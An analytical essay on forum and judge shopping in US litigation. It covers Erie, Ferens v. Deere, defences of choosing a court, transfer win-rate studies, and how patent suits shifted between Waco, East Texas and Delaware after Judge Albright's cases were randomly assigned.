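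Differences between states remained, and the Court accepted them as a consequence of the federal system. *Erie* and *Klaxon* may have made the choice of state more important. Under *Swift*, federal courts across the country were supposed to apply one general common law. After 1941 each followed the courts of its own state, so a plaintiff who wanted favourable law had more reason to compare federal courts in different states. This partly supports the view that gaming moves elsewhere. But plaintiffs could already exploit the same differences by suing in state courts, and the opinions don't show how many plaintiffs began to file in other states because of these rulings.

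### A Pennsylvania injury with a Mississippi time limit

Albert Ferens exploited a remaining gap. He lost his right hand in a combine harvester on his Pennsylvania farm and let the state's two-year limit for injury suits pass. In the third year after the accident, he and his wife filed two suits against the manufacturer, Deere. In a Pennsylvania federal court, they claimed breach of contract and warranty, which were still timely. They brought the injury claim in a federal court in Mississippi, where Deere did business. Mississippi's courts would have applied the state's own six-year limit, and under *Klaxon* the federal court there had to do the same.

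The couple then asked the Mississippi judge to transfer the injury claim to Pennsylvania. They argued, correctly, that Pennsylvania was more convenient, since none of the witnesses or documents were in Mississippi. Deere did not object. When their lawyer was asked at the U.S. Supreme Court hearing whether they had filed in Mississippi to get its time limit, he answered, "There is no question about that."

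The plan depended on Mississippi's time limit still applying after the case was transferred, which an earlier correction had made plausible. In *Van Dusen v. Barrack* (1964), defendants sued over an air crash in Boston Harbor wanted to move more than 40 suits from Pennsylvania to Massachusetts. The Supreme Court held that a transfer at a defendant's request does not change the applicable law, because defendants could otherwise use transfers to shop for better law. The Ferenses wanted the same rule for a transfer they had requested themselves.

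The lower courts tried to stop the couple. The Pennsylvania federal court applied the two-year limit and dismissed the injury claim in 1986. The appeals court agreed. As Chief Judge Gibbons recalled in his second opinion on the case, it first thought the Constitution barred Mississippi from applying its own limit to a Pennsylvania accident. The Supreme Court sent the case back after ruling in another suit that states may apply their own limits in such cases. The appeals court then ruled against the couple again, this time because they had asked for the transfer themselves.

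In March 1990 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy argued mainly that the Ferenses could have had the six-year limit anyway by staying in Mississippi. If plaintiffs lost the favourable law by transferring, some would hold the trial in a distant court, which would burden witnesses and the courts. Others would file there and wait for the defendant to ask for a transfer, which would leave the law unchanged under *Van Dusen*. A separate rule for plaintiffs would also cause disputes when both sides wanted a transfer or when the judge ordered one without being asked. Kennedy admitted that the ruling might reward conduct that "seems manipulative."

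Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, called the Mississippi court "merely a way station". A federal court in Pennsylvania would now hear a claim that a Pennsylvania state court would have dismissed as too late, the kind of difference *Erie* and *Klaxon* were supposed to remove. Scalia would have made the couple litigate in either Mississippi or Pennsylvania and accept the law of the state they chose.

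Scalia was right that the decision reopened part of the gap. Kennedy replied that plaintiffs gained only convenience, but he weakened that reply by conceding that some would not sue at all if the trial had to be far away. For those plaintiffs, an easy transfer determines whether there is a lawsuit. The Ferenses kept the full benefit of the longer limit. Other plaintiffs could do the same only if they could sue the defendant in a state whose longer limit applied to their claim and a judge there agreed to a transfer. Mississippi's six-year limit was already gone by 1990.

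The majority understood the exploit and allowed it because it thought a rule against it would do more harm than good. Courts that learn about a gap therefore don't always close it. But the record from 1928 to 1990 also doesn't fit the strong claim that gaming returns in full. The taxi company's device stopped working, and defendants could not get more favorable law by transferring a case. Plaintiffs kept the choice among states that they had before *Erie*, and *Ferens* made that choice easier to use.

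### Exploits that never reach a judgment

The main objection to this view is that a court can correct only the cases that reach it. AI developers face a similar limit when they retrain a reward model, since they can correct only the errors they have found. In litigation, the party who benefits from an exploit can also pay to keep it from reaching a judge, as Galanter's repeat players do.

Suppose a finance company uses a doubtful contract clause to collect $1,000 a year from each of 10,000 customers. One customer sues for her $1,000, and she has an even chance of winning a ruling that would end the practice. Her claim is worth $500 to her before costs. The company would lose $10 million a year if she won, so it would readily pay her $20,000 to drop the case. So the suit that would do the most to correct the law is the least likely to reach judgment.

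Buying off opponents works only while few of them sue. If ten customers sue each year and each receives $20,000, the company spends $200,000 to protect $10 million. If a thousand sue, it spends $20 million and would do better to drop the clause. Large settlements also tend to attract more claimants. So even when settlements prevent a ruling, they can make the exploit unprofitable if enough of the people it harms know about it and can afford a lawyer.

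Whether the opponent wants a ruling also matters. The Commissioner in *Gregory* would see the same scheme on other tax returns, and a payment from one taxpayer would not have settled the question. The government considered the issue important, so it did not oppose Gregory's request for Supreme Court review. The Erie Railroad and Deere were also repeat players. A single customer of the finance company has no such reason to refuse $20,000.

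Judges can sometimes do more with a case than the parties ask. According to Butler's dissent in *Erie*, neither side had raised the constitutional question on which the Court overturned *Swift*. The railroad had argued only that Pennsylvania's decisions should govern the accident. But the Court still needed a case. If the railroad had settled with Tompkins, the justices would have had to wait for another, and companies could have kept reincorporating across state lines until then.

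## The view that choosing a court is a legitimate use of the law

Some lawyers and scholars argue that if the law lets a plaintiff sue in any of five courts, she is using the law as written when she picks the one where she expects to do best. They reject the assumption, shared by the previous two views, that choosing a court for advantage is an exploit. Those views disagree about whether courts can stop it.

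### Strategy and cheating

Bassett (2006) argues in *The Forum Game* that choosing a court is a legitimate use of the law in suits within the United States. She thinks lawyers confuse strategy with cheating when they call litigation a game and then accuse one another of playing games. Cheating means dishonest, unethical, illegal or unauthorised conduct, whereas the law expressly authorises the choice of court. It sets out the courts where it would be fair to make the defendant answer and lets the plaintiff pick any of them.

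Bassett lists five overlapping considerations behind the choice of court: federal or state court, which state, which substantive law, which procedure, and personal factors such as travel or the judges' reputations. She argues that the U.S. Supreme Court has condemned forum shopping only in one narrow setting, the balance between federal and state courts. The Court did not object to Kathy Keeton's search for a state with a long time limit for suing. As Juenger (1989) noted in *Forum Shopping, Domestic and International*, Justice William Rehnquist calmly described the "litigation strategy of countless plaintiffs" who look for favourable rules or sympathetic local people.

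Lawyers also owe it to their clients to look for the best court. Bassett thinks that failing to do so would usually be malpractice, so it makes little sense to blame lawyers for it. James Ho, a federal appeals judge whose court reviews decisions from Texas, agrees in *Forum Shopping, Forum Shaming, and the Fear of Being Booed* (2025). He expects lawyers to favour their clients but judges to be impartial, and he thinks the real danger is judges who tilt their rulings to attract cases.

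Bassett is less convincing on whether forum shopping harms defendants. She notes that no state lets a plaintiff recover from a blameless defendant, so a defendant who complains about high damages in the plaintiff's chosen court has already lost on the facts. But a defendant who settles pays without any proof of fault. She accepts that some courts may pressure defendants to settle weak claims, and suggests that the fault may lie with settlement in general. Her categories also group a judge's reputation with the convenience of the courthouse, although only the judge's reputation is likely to affect who wins.

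### What defendants can do

Bassett complains that critics talk only about plaintiffs. Defendants have their own ways of influencing where a case goes, and these differ in whose agreement they need:

| Move | What it does | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Takes a suit from a state court to a federal one | Nobody's, if the case qualifies |
| Transfer | Sends a federal suit to another federal district | The judge who has the case |
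| *Forum non conveniens* | Ends the suit so that the plaintiff can sue elsewhere | The judge who has the case |
| Pre-emptive suit | Asks a court of the likely defendant's choice to declare that it is not liable | Nobody's to file, though the judge may decline to hear it |
| Forum clause | Fixes the court by contract before any dispute | The other party to the contract |
| Arbitration clause | Replaces the court with a private decision-maker | The other party to the contract |

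Governments choose courts too. Ho notes that when the US Justice Department sued Texas over a floating barrier in the Rio Grande, it filed in Austin, although the area where the events took place has its own federal court, more than 200 miles from Austin. He adds that California's attorney general files certain suits in San Francisco, where presidents of the same party appointed every judge who might be assigned the case.

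### Experience, speed and access

A plaintiff may want a particular judge because that judge is good at the job. IPWatchdog's *As Judge Albright Prepares to Leave the Bench* defends Alan Albright, the judge who made Waco popular with patent owners, in this way. He had been a patent lawyer, and he held the parties to a known schedule. A Waco lawyer who had worked closely with him recalls that he settled disputes over evidence by telephone, where many courts require expensive written motions. According to the article, lawyers on both sides considered him fair. However, IPWatchdog is a trade publication sympathetic to patent owners, and the article's main source practises in Waco, which gained business from the patent cases.

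Filing patterns give this defence some support. Anderson (2015), in *Court Competition for Patent Cases*, points out that every federal district applies the same patent law, because one appeals court hears all patent appeals. The studies he cites found that patent owners won most often in the Northern District of Texas, yet plaintiffs preferred the Eastern District of Texas and Delaware, so they were not choosing on win rates alone. He concludes that procedure explains much of the preference.

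Win rates are a poor measure of what a plaintiff gains, though, because they leave out settlements and because a court that favours plaintiffs may attract weaker claims and so have an ordinary win rate. Anderson himself thinks that forum shopping has harmed the patent system.

Other plaintiffs need a choice of court because the obvious one would give them nothing. Bookman (2016) argues in *The Unsung Virtues of Global Forum Shopping* that forum shopping across borders promotes access to justice, enforcement of regulations and reform of the law. She cites Justice Jackson's point that a choice of several courts helps ensure that at least one is available.

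Bookman's example of enforcement is Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that it had rigged its diesel cars to pass American emissions tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of pollution. Volkswagen had gamed a fixed test, and lawsuits in many countries helped to punish it. Exploiting a rule becomes riskier if plaintiffs can look for a court willing to hear them. But the largest payment in Bookman's account, a settlement of $14.7 billion, went to American drivers suing at home, so it is weak evidence about shopping between countries.

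She has a better example in a 1980 case, in which a Paraguayan family sued a Paraguayan police official in New York over a killing by torture in Paraguay, then a dictatorship. Public-interest lawyers persuaded a federal appeals court to hear the claim under a long-neglected statute. Many human rights suits followed, and Congress passed a law for victims of torture. But the Supreme Court later limited the older statute to claims that "touch and concern" the United States.

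Bookman also describes an Austrian law student who complained to Ireland's privacy regulator about Facebook. He found the regulator slow, withdrew most of his complaints and sued in Austria, where he invited users around the world to assign him their claims. But the ruling that overturned the rules on sending personal data from Europe to America came from the part of the dispute he had left in Ireland, so that reform did not result from his change of court.

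### What happened to cases that moved

*Exorcising the Evil of Forum-Shopping*, a 1995 study by Clermont and Eisenberg, found that moving a case has a large effect on who wins. If courts differed only in speed and convenience, the effect would be expected to be small. The study used records of three million federal civil cases. Among cases that reached judgment, plaintiffs won 58 per cent of those that stayed in the original court and 29 per cent of those that a judge transferred to another district. Clermont and Eisenberg later defended the study in *Simplifying the Choice of Forum*.

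In *Simplifying the Choice of Forum*, the article they were replying to, Steinberg (1997) attributed the gap to default judgments. A court enters one when a defendant fails to respond or seriously misbehaves, and the plaintiff nearly always wins. About 32 per cent of judgments in untransferred cases were defaults, against 4 per cent in transferred ones, since a defendant who has fought for a transfer seldom ignores the suit. Steinberg noted that this 28-point difference almost equalled the 29-point difference in win rates.

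The two figures can't be compared in that way, because defaults were much more common in cases that were not transferred. Of every 100 judgments in those cases, plaintiffs won 58, including 32 by default. Without the defaults, they won 26 of 68, or 38 per cent. The same calculation for transferred cases gives 25 wins out of 96, or 26 per cent. The researchers' own counts without defaults were 41 and 27 per cent. Defaults therefore account for about half of the gap in win rates.

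Clermont and Eisenberg then used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding other recorded factors constant. They estimated that a transfer cuts a plaintiff's chance of winning from 50 per cent to 40. They suspected that the true drop was larger, because 64 per cent of transferred cases ended in dismissal without a judgment, compared with 53 per cent of other cases, which suggests that many plaintiffs give up after a transfer. Their later study of removal from state to federal court found a fall from 50 per cent to 39.

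With $2 million at stake and the original trial costs, a fall of ten points would cut the expected settlement for the farmer with the burnt barn from $1.1 million to $900,000.

But the transferred cases may have been different from the start. A regression can adjust only for what the records contain, and court records don't measure how good a claim is. A plaintiff with a weak claim has more reason to look for a distant, friendly court, and a defendant with a strong defence has more reason to pay for a transfer motion. Plaintiffs in such cases would do worse than average in any court. The figures for removal have the same weakness, because defendants decide which cases to remove. A better study would use courts that assign cases to judges at random, and compare cases assigned to judges who readily grant transfers with those assigned to judges who seldom do.

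The two sides also disagreed about what a fall in the win rate would mean. Clermont and Eisenberg thought it would show that results had become more accurate, because a judge orders a transfer only when the new court is clearly better. Steinberg replied that the data show only that defendants do better in courts they have asked for. Clermont and Eisenberg are right that a defendant can't transfer a case alone, but a judge's view that a court is more convenient is weak evidence that its verdicts are more accurate. Neither side had a separate measure of who deserved to win.

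Defendants ask for a transfer in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, and Clermont and Eisenberg wrote that in most of the rest the plaintiff has chosen "a basically fair forum." Even so, they thought plaintiffs' first choice was "a little too wide." Steinberg argued that Congress or the courts should narrow the choice if the court affects the outcome, and that the present choice is harmless if it doesn't.

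### A test for legitimate choice

People game a rule only if their conduct defeats its purpose. Gregory's six-day company defeated the purpose of the reorganisation statute. It is less clear that a plaintiff defeats any purpose by choosing among proper courts, because venue law exists partly to give her that choice.

Federal jurisdiction over disputes between citizens of different states shows the difficulty. Its traditional purpose is to protect outsiders from bias in state courts. Yet Dodson reports in *Why Do In-State Plaintiffs Invoke Diversity Jurisdiction?* that plaintiffs suing in their own state file more than half of the domestic cases that begin in federal court on this basis. The farmer did the same. A judge who held litigants strictly to the traditional purpose might call this gaming, while Bassett would say that the farmer chose between two courts the law offers.

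But courts also exist to decide cases on their merits, a purpose that venue rules don't state. This suggests a test based on what the plaintiff's choice changes. Choosing a court for the cost, speed and competence of its proceedings is legitimate, but choosing it to change the outcome for claims of equal merit defeats the purpose of having a trial.

Choosing a court for its costs needs scrutiny, because those costs affect settlements. In the settlement formula from the burnt-barn case, increasing only the defendant's costs raises the expected settlement without strengthening the claim. If a court saves both sides the same amount, the expected settlement stays the same, but some plaintiffs who could not afford to sue now can.

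A more competent judge also changes outcomes, but by deciding more cases correctly. Suppose an ordinary judge decides 80 per cent of cases correctly and an expert decides 90 per cent correctly. With the expert, the chance of winning rises from 80 to 90 per cent for a plaintiff who ought to win, and falls from 20 to 10 per cent for one who ought to lose. A judge who leans towards plaintiffs might also give the first plaintiff a 90 per cent chance, but would raise the second's to perhaps 30 per cent. If plaintiffs choose a court for its expertise, we would therefore expect those with weak claims to avoid it.

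The test works only among courts that apply the same law. Keeton's claim was too late everywhere except New Hampshire, so its merit depended on where she filed. In such cases one has to ask whether the state meant to offer its remedy to people like her. Bassett thinks states often do, and sometimes write their laws to attract litigants.

### A patent suit and a challenge to a national policy

Suppose a patent owner sues a manufacturer with factories in two districts. She has a 30 per cent chance of winning $10 million, and a trial would cost her $1.5 million and the manufacturer $2.5 million. If we ignore the risk that she loses the patent, the expected settlement is $3.5 million. She files with an experienced judge who handles disputes over evidence by telephone, which saves each side $200,000. The settlement doesn't change, and both sides benefit if the case goes to trial, so this reason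 for choosing the judge passes the test.

The same judge almost never pauses a suit while the Patent Office re-examines the patent. If other judges would have done so here, and going ahead costs the manufacturer an extra $600,000 and the owner nothing, the expected settlement rises to $3.8 million. This part of the attraction fails the test, even though it concerns only procedure. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about Waco and Marshall, two Texas towns where, it argues, judges' procedures give patent owners leverage in settlement talks. A specialist judge can therefore attract plaintiffs for both good and bad reasons in the same case.

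Suppose an association with members in every state challenges a new federal rule, and files in a division whose only judge has struck down similar rules. The case depends on documents and legal argument, so it would cost about the same anywhere. The judge is no expert in the subject. If the association would have a 40 per cent chance of winning before a judge drawn from the whole district and an 80 per cent chance before this one, nearly all it gains from its choice of court is a better chance of winning with the same case.

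Ho would answer that people in small towns deserve a judge nearby. He gave his defence of single-judge divisions in Midland, Texas, where most of the district's 17 judges are hundreds of miles away. Distance is a good reason for a Midland rancher to sue in Midland over an order affecting his land, but a poor one for an association that could have sued near any of its members. Ho's evidence that officials of both parties pick favourable courts shows that the practice is common, but those officials also lack a good reason if they chose a court for its judges' leanings.

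The association might also deny that the judge leans, because it believes that the rule is unlawful and that this judge reads the statute correctly. The test needs a standard of merit that neither side has picked, such as the average ruling of the district's judges or the eventual decision on appeal. Either standard can be wrong, and in politically divided areas of law people will dispute both.

### Who chooses first

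Even when a plaintiff has good reasons for her choice of court, the defendant has no say in it. Gugliuzza and Anderson (2024), in *Where Are the Patent Judge Shoppers Going?*, call it "wildly unfair to allow one party to handpick the judge." The defendant's options only partly make up for this. A defendant already in federal court cannot use removal, and the judge the plaintiff chose decides any request for transfer. Klerman and Reilly, in *Forum Selling*, add that some judges want more cases and so have a reason to favour plaintiffs, who decide where to file.

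Plaintiffs don't always choose first, though. In a contract dispute, the company that drafted the contract may have named the court or required arbitration years earlier, and a customer who signs a standard form seldom has a say. The complaint that one side gets to choose first then applies to the company, which is often a repeat litigant and the defendant. In patent suits between strangers and challenges to government policy, no contract limits the plaintiff's choice of court.

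*Rethinking Forum Shopping in Cyberspace* uses game theory to examine who chooses whether and where to sue. When one party controls both choices, it predicts widespread adverse selection, in which the wrong cases are brought, and moral hazard, in which people behave worse because others bear the consequences. It predicts neither problem when neither party has these choices.

*Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* argues that too many litigants now know the benefits of judge shopping for the practice to disappear, and proposes giving both parties some choice of judge. One way would be to draw three judges by lot and let each side strike one. If both sides know the judges equally well, the plaintiff strikes the judge least favourable to her and the defendant strikes the one most favourable to her, which leaves the middle one. In the model of normally distributed leans, the middle judge's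 lean averages zero, as it would for a single judge drawn by lot, but its standard deviation is about a third smaller.

An insurer that knows all three judges would still do better than a farmer who knows none. And when a judge blocks a federal rule nationwide, the decision affects people who had no part in choosing the judge, even if the two parties shared that choice fairly.

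## Does closing a favoured court reduce the shopping or move it? Patent cases in Texas

A reform that closes one popular court and leaves the others open tests whether forum shopping shrinks or moves. American patent litigation has had two such reforms since 2017. First, the U.S. Supreme Court made it harder to sue in East Texas, and plaintiffs soon gathered before a single judge in West Texas. Then his court began assigning those cases at random, and filings in East Texas rose again. The filing counts suggest that some suits disappeared instead of moving, at least for a year or so.

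### From East Texas to Waco

The Eastern District of Texas received 1,513 patent suits in 2013, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Patent Pendulum Swings Back From West to Eastern District* (2024). Delaware was second with 1,336, and no other district had more than 417. Until 2017, a patent owner could sue a company in almost any district where it sold the product. That year, the Supreme Court held in *TC Heartland v. Kraft Foods* that for patent suits a company resides only in the state where it is incorporated. A patent owner must now sue an American company there or in a district where it has a regular place of business. Patent owners could still sue most large public companies in Delaware, where those companies are incorporated. East Texas's share of the country's patent suits fell from more than 40 per cent to 10 per cent within a few years, according to the law firm Finnegan's *East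 Texas Reclaims Its Patent Crown* (2026).

In September 2018 the former patent lawyer Alan Albright became a judge of the Western District of Texas. He lived in Austin but took the empty courthouse in Waco, 100 miles north, where the assignment rules gave him every civil case. Courts decide patent venue by district, and this one includes Austin and San Antonio. A patent owner could therefore file suit in Waco against a technology company with an office in Austin.

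Albright promoted his court to patent owners in speeches, in interviews and at conferences. A local newspaper reported in early 2019 that he had "let it be known in no uncertain terms" that he wanted patent cases. He adopted a standard schedule, with a hearing on the meaning of the patent's terms five months after the first case conference and a trial one year after that.

An early trial date saves time, but it could also be enough to deprive a defendant in Waco of one defence. A company accused of infringing a patent can ask the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal within the Patent Office, to cancel the patent. That review takes about 18 months, and the Board has often declined to start one when a court would hold its trial first.

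The law professors Anderson and Gugliuzza, as summarised by the advocacy blog Patent Progress (2020), thought four features drew plaintiffs to Albright: the schedule, his refusal to transfer cases, his unwillingness to pause them, and his doubtful readings of appellate rulings on venue and on what inventors can patent. One of his former clerks told Bloomberg Law (*Judge Albright’s Exit to Reverberate Among Texas Patent Cases*, 2026) that defence lawyers attacked him for being fair, fast and efficient.

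Patent suits in the district rose from 17 a quarter in the year before he arrived to about 140 a quarter over the next three years, and he heard nearly all of them. Helmers and Love (2023), in *Welcome to Waco! The Impact of Judge-Shopping on Litigation*, estimated that plaintiffs filed around 460 suits over 33 months that they would not have filed without the chance to choose him. At 140 a quarter, the district would have received about 1,540 suits in that time, so these made up roughly three in ten. Plaintiffs would have filed the rest in other courts. A favoured court can therefore increase the total number of suits, and closing it might reduce that number.

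### Reversals on appeal, then a lottery

Defendants could try to get their suits moved out of Waco one at a time. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, forcefully reversed several of Albright's refusals to transfer suits. Lawyers were already writing about the appeals court's repeated criticism by September 2021, yet a quarter of the country's patent suits went to Waco that year. A reversal helps a defendant who is willing to pay to contest the venue, but a plaintiff who wants a quick settlement may have one before the appeals court rules. The reversals continued even after Albright left. *Fed. Circ. Overrules Albright, Sends Google IP Suit To Calif* (Weld, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Federal Circuit ordered a suit by the University of Southern California against Google to move to California.

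Pressure from Washington had more effect. In November 2021 Senators Thom Tillis and Patrick Leahy complained to Chief Justice John Roberts about a judge who "openly solicited cases", and Roberts called for a review of assignment rules. On 25 July 2022 the chief judge of the Western District, Orlando Garcia, ordered that patent suits filed in Waco be assigned at random among the district's 12 judges, including Albright. Garcia's successor, Alia Moses, renewed the order in December.

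The order applied only to patent suits filed in Waco (Akin Gump, *New Patent Cases Filed in Waco Will Be Randomly Assigned*, 2022), so plaintiffs who filed in the district's other divisions could still predict their judge. The district also routinely sent a new suit to whichever judge already had a related one.

### How far filings in Waco fell

Ganglmair and colleagues used the order to estimate how much plaintiffs had valued the choice of judge. They compared the change in monthly patent filings in the Western District with the change over the same months in 78 other districts (difference-in-differences), which cancels out national trends that affect both groups. They also allowed for lasting differences between courts.

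They found that the Western District lost nearly 54 filings a month relative to the other courts, a fall of 71 per cent from its average of 76 in the year before the order. Filings by non-practising entities, firms that earn money by asserting patents but don't make products under them, fell by about 72 per cent. One such firm filed an unusual number of suits in June 2022, but the estimated fall is still 48 filings a month when it is excluded. Suits that moved from Waco to the comparison courts would exaggerate the fall, but only slightly, because each of the 78 courts would have gained less than one suit a month on average.

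The 71 per cent figure probably overstates how much total filings fell in the first year. The researchers left related suits out of the post-order count because the lottery did not apply to them. They describe separating out such suits only from 25 July 2022, so the earlier count seems to include them. That count of 76 suits a month comes to 912 a year, close to the district's total of 911 for fiscal 2022 in court statistics compiled by 蛭田 and 赤木 (2026) in *テキサス州西部地区連邦地裁のオルブライト判事が今夏に退任意向*, a note from the New York office of Japan's trade agency.

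Counting related suits in both periods makes the initial fall much smaller. The law firm Goodwin counted 540 patent suits in Waco from August 2021 to February 2022 and 403 in the same months a year later, a fall of 25 per cent. Across the whole district, suits were 33 per cent below their fiscal 2022 level in fiscal 2023 and 58 per cent below it by fiscal 2024. So the order had a large effect, but it took about two years to show fully in the totals.

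Helmers and Love disclose financial support from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies. Patent owners often sue its members, who gain if patent suits become rarer or less predictable for plaintiffs. The funding is more reason for caution about the study's policy advice, which is to assign cases more randomly, than about its filing counts, which anyone can check against court records. The *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* has accepted a later version, *Randomly Albright*.

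### Eleven per cent or half?

After the order, Albright received an average of 11 per cent of each month's new and unrelated patent suits in Waco. But Goodwin found that he received 49 per cent of all patent suits filed there in the first seven months. RPX's *Judge Albright Still Sees Most of Waco's Patent Cases* (2024) put his share at 48 per cent in the second quarter of 2024.

Related suits account for most of the difference. In October 2022 one plaintiff, Cedar Lane Technologies, filed 18 suits, and all of them went to Albright because he was already hearing others like them. Suppose he received every related suit and 11 per cent of the rest. His overall share would be 49 per cent if about 43 per cent of the suits were related:

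0.43 × 1 + 0.57 × 0.11 ≈ 0.49

Goodwin doubted that related suits explained everything, and the research data offer some support for his view. Albright had 34 of the 198 unrelated suits that Ganglmair and colleagues used to compare judges. That is 17 per cent, nearly twice his expected share in an even draw among 11 judges. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone steered particular cases to him. The researchers checked 21 characteristics of the plaintiffs, defendants and patents, and found only a slight difference, in the size of the defendants.

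Under the practice on related cases, a plaintiff who already had a suit before Albright could still sue another company over the same patent and expect to get him again. The Western District of Texas' *Order re Patent Cases* (2024) continued the lottery from 30 May of that year and required parties who wanted to bring related patent suits together to file a motion and justify it. By the first quarter of 2025, Albright had just 2 per cent of the nation's patent cases, according to RPX's *West Texas Judge Climbs the Rankings Using Judge Albright’s Playbook*.

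### What plaintiffs got from Albright

The lottery allowed a fairer comparison between Albright and the other judges than was possible between courts in the studies of transferred cases. Ganglmair and colleagues found that Albright scheduled the hearing on the meaning of the patent's terms 100 days earlier than the other judges did, and the trial 212 days earlier. Only 35 cases had a hearing date and 27 had a trial date, but the differences are large and fit his published schedule.

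They also concluded that defendants before Albright were less likely to seek a stay while the Board reviewed the patent, and less likely to argue that it covered something inventors can't patent. That is plausible, since defendants might well not bother with a motion they expect him to deny, but the evidence is thin. None of his 34 cases had a motion of either kind, while his colleagues' 164 cases had about three requests for a stay and four motions on patentability. Even if defendants filed at the same rates before Albright as before his colleagues, 34 cases would include no stay requests 53 per cent of the time and no motions on patentability 43 per cent of the time.

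Requests for transfer were about as common in Albright's cases as in his colleagues', and a similar share of cases settled. The settlement amounts are confidential, so if an early trial date helps plaintiffs mainly by getting them larger settlements, as the bargaining model predicts, these data can't show it.

### Who moves and who stops suing

Whether a plaintiff who loses her favourite judge goes elsewhere or gives up depends on what else she stands to lose. The burnt-barn formula left out the risk to a patent. Let N be what the owner would lose if her patent became invalid, such as future licence fees, and let μ be the chance of that if she loses her case. As before, ω is her chance of winning, W the award, and cP and cD the two sides' costs. A trial is then worth

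π = ωW − (1 − ω)μN − cP

to her, and the expected settlement is

S = ωW − (1 − ω)μN/2 + (cD − cP)/2

If π is negative, her threat of a trial is not credible and she doesn't sue.

Ganglmair and colleagues illustrate the model with an even chance of winning, costs of 1/4 for each side and an award of 1 in West Texas. The risk of invalidity is 1/8 before Albright and 1/4 before any other judge. After the order, the owner has a 1/10 chance of drawing him, so her average risk in Waco is 0.2375. Suppose she could win 1.15 in another court, perhaps from an infringer with larger sales, but moving there would cost her 1/20. The table shows one owner who would lose 2 if her patent became invalid and another who would lose 3. Settlements in another court are net of the cost of moving.

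| | Waco, Albright certain | Waco, by lot | Another court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 2: value of a trial | 0.125 | 0.013 | 0.075 |
| Loss of 2: expected settlement | 0.438 | 0.381 | 0.400 |
| Loss of 3: value of a trial | 0.063 | −0.106 | −0.050 |
| Loss of 3: expected settlement | 0.406 | no suit | no suit |

Both owners sue in Waco while they can be sure of Albright. After the order, the owner who would lose 2 moves to another court. Staying in Waco would have left her 0.056 worse off because of the lottery, and moving recovers 0.019 of that, or one third. The owner who would lose 3 stops suing because she can no longer credibly threaten a trial in any court. With these numbers, owners who would lose between 0.8 and 2.6 move, and those who would lose between 2.6 and 4 stop suing.

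The model therefore predicts that owners of valuable but weak patents will stop suing. The patents that owners still asserted in Waco give some support for this. Their families averaged 5.3 related patents, compared with 7.5 before the order, and a small family usually means that the owner expected less from the invention. But average family size in Waco would also have fallen if the owners who left had sued elsewhere instead of giving up. The model's prediction about large non-practising entities failed. They should find it easiest to sue elsewhere, but the typical one still filing in Waco was larger than before.

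The prediction that some owners stop suing also assumes that no other court is as safe for a patent as Albright's. Suppose instead that a plaintiff could file in a town where she had a 90 per cent chance of getting a judge just like him, with an award of 1 and the same cost of moving. For the owner who would lose 3, a trial there is worth 0.044 and the expected settlement is 0.347 after the cost of moving, so she goes back to suing.

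Marshall, in East Texas, comes close to this in predictability. A January 2023 order left Judge Rodney Gilstrap with 90 per cent of the civil cases filed there. A patent may be at greater risk in his court than it was in Albright's, but the example shows how suits that stop when one court closes can resume when another offers similar certainty.

### Where the missing suits went

Ganglmair and colleagues looked for the missing suits in other courts up to October 2023. They tracked plaintiffs who had previously sued in Waco and the patents those plaintiffs had asserted there, and counted East Texas separately. They found no clear increase outside West Texas in suits by those plaintiffs or over those patents, and inferred that most of the missing suits had stopped rather than moved.

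They also mention in a footnote what the earlier work by Helmers and Love would imply. In that study, about a third of Albright's suits were new and two thirds had come from other courts. If the process ran in reverse when the lottery began, 18 of the 54 missing suits a month would no longer have been filed, and 36 a month, or about 430 a year, would have gone to other courts. The two findings are hard to reconcile over the first 15 months, but later filings, shown in the court statistics compiled by 蛭田 and 赤木, make this easier. Fiscal years end in September, so 2023 is the first full year after the order. The final column gives the combined share of the two Texas districts.

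| Fiscal year | East Texas | West Texas | Delaware | Northern Illinois | All districts | East and West Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 453 | 920 | 855 | 144 | 4,024 | 34% |
| 2022 | 471 | 911 | 781 | 196 | 3,896 | 35% |
| 2023 | 542 | 607 | 475 | 207 | 3,259 | 35% |
| 2024 | 1,016 | 379 | 392 | 345 | 3,638 | 38% |
| 2025 | 1,266 | 483 | 501 | 410 | 4,422 | 40% |

In the first year, the suits seem to have disappeared rather than moved to other courts. Filings in West Texas and Delaware fell by a combined 610, while filings in all other districts combined went from 2,204 to 2,177. The following year, filings in East Texas nearly doubled. That rise began around when the researchers' data ended, so their finding of no clear shift is sound for the period they studied but is little evidence about the long run.

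Several things could explain the delay. Patent owners with suits already before Albright could keep filing related ones. The first lottery order ran only until December 2022, and plaintiffs could not know that Moses would renew it. At first, a plaintiff who drew another judge might also still get much of what she had wanted from Albright. Bloomberg Law's *West Texas Still Tops Patent Venues, Even After Cases Randomized* (2022) reported that at least two of the judges who took Waco cases had adopted patent rules very similar to his. Albright also offered his colleagues the use of his magistrate judge, Derek Gilliland, a former patent litigator who could run a case up to trial.

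Lawyers who defend patent suits say plaintiffs switched from one Texas court to another. Ricardo Bonilla told Bloomberg Law in 2024 that plaintiffs had filed almost every 2022 case against his clients in West Texas, but that many of his clients were now defending cases in East Texas. He said plaintiffs wanted consistency rather than a "roulette wheel". Wasif Qureshi recalled the opposite move a few years earlier, when most of his clients' cases were in East Texas until Albright took the bench in West Texas. These are a few lawyers' impressions, but they saw the same kinds of plaintiff sue the same companies in a different court.

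The two Texas districts' combined share of national filings stayed near 35 per cent through the order and then rose, while East Texas overtook West Texas. If West Texas had kept its 2022 share, it would have received about 1,034 suits in fiscal 2025, or 551 more than it did. East Texas received 731 more than its 2022 share would have given it. That increase is larger than the West Texas shortfall, although totals can't prove that the same plaintiffs moved.

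### Delaware's disclosure orders and other causes

Some of the growth in East Texas may have come from Delaware. In April 2022 Delaware's chief judge, Colm Connolly, issued a standing order requiring parties to disclose who was paying for a lawsuit. He then held hearings on whether certain plaintiffs were complying. Bloomberg Law compared the 21 weeks after the Waco order with the same weeks of 2021. Patent filings fell by 4 per cent nationally, by 20 per cent in West Texas, where plaintiffs could no longer be nearly certain of getting their preferred judge, and by 31 per cent in Delaware.

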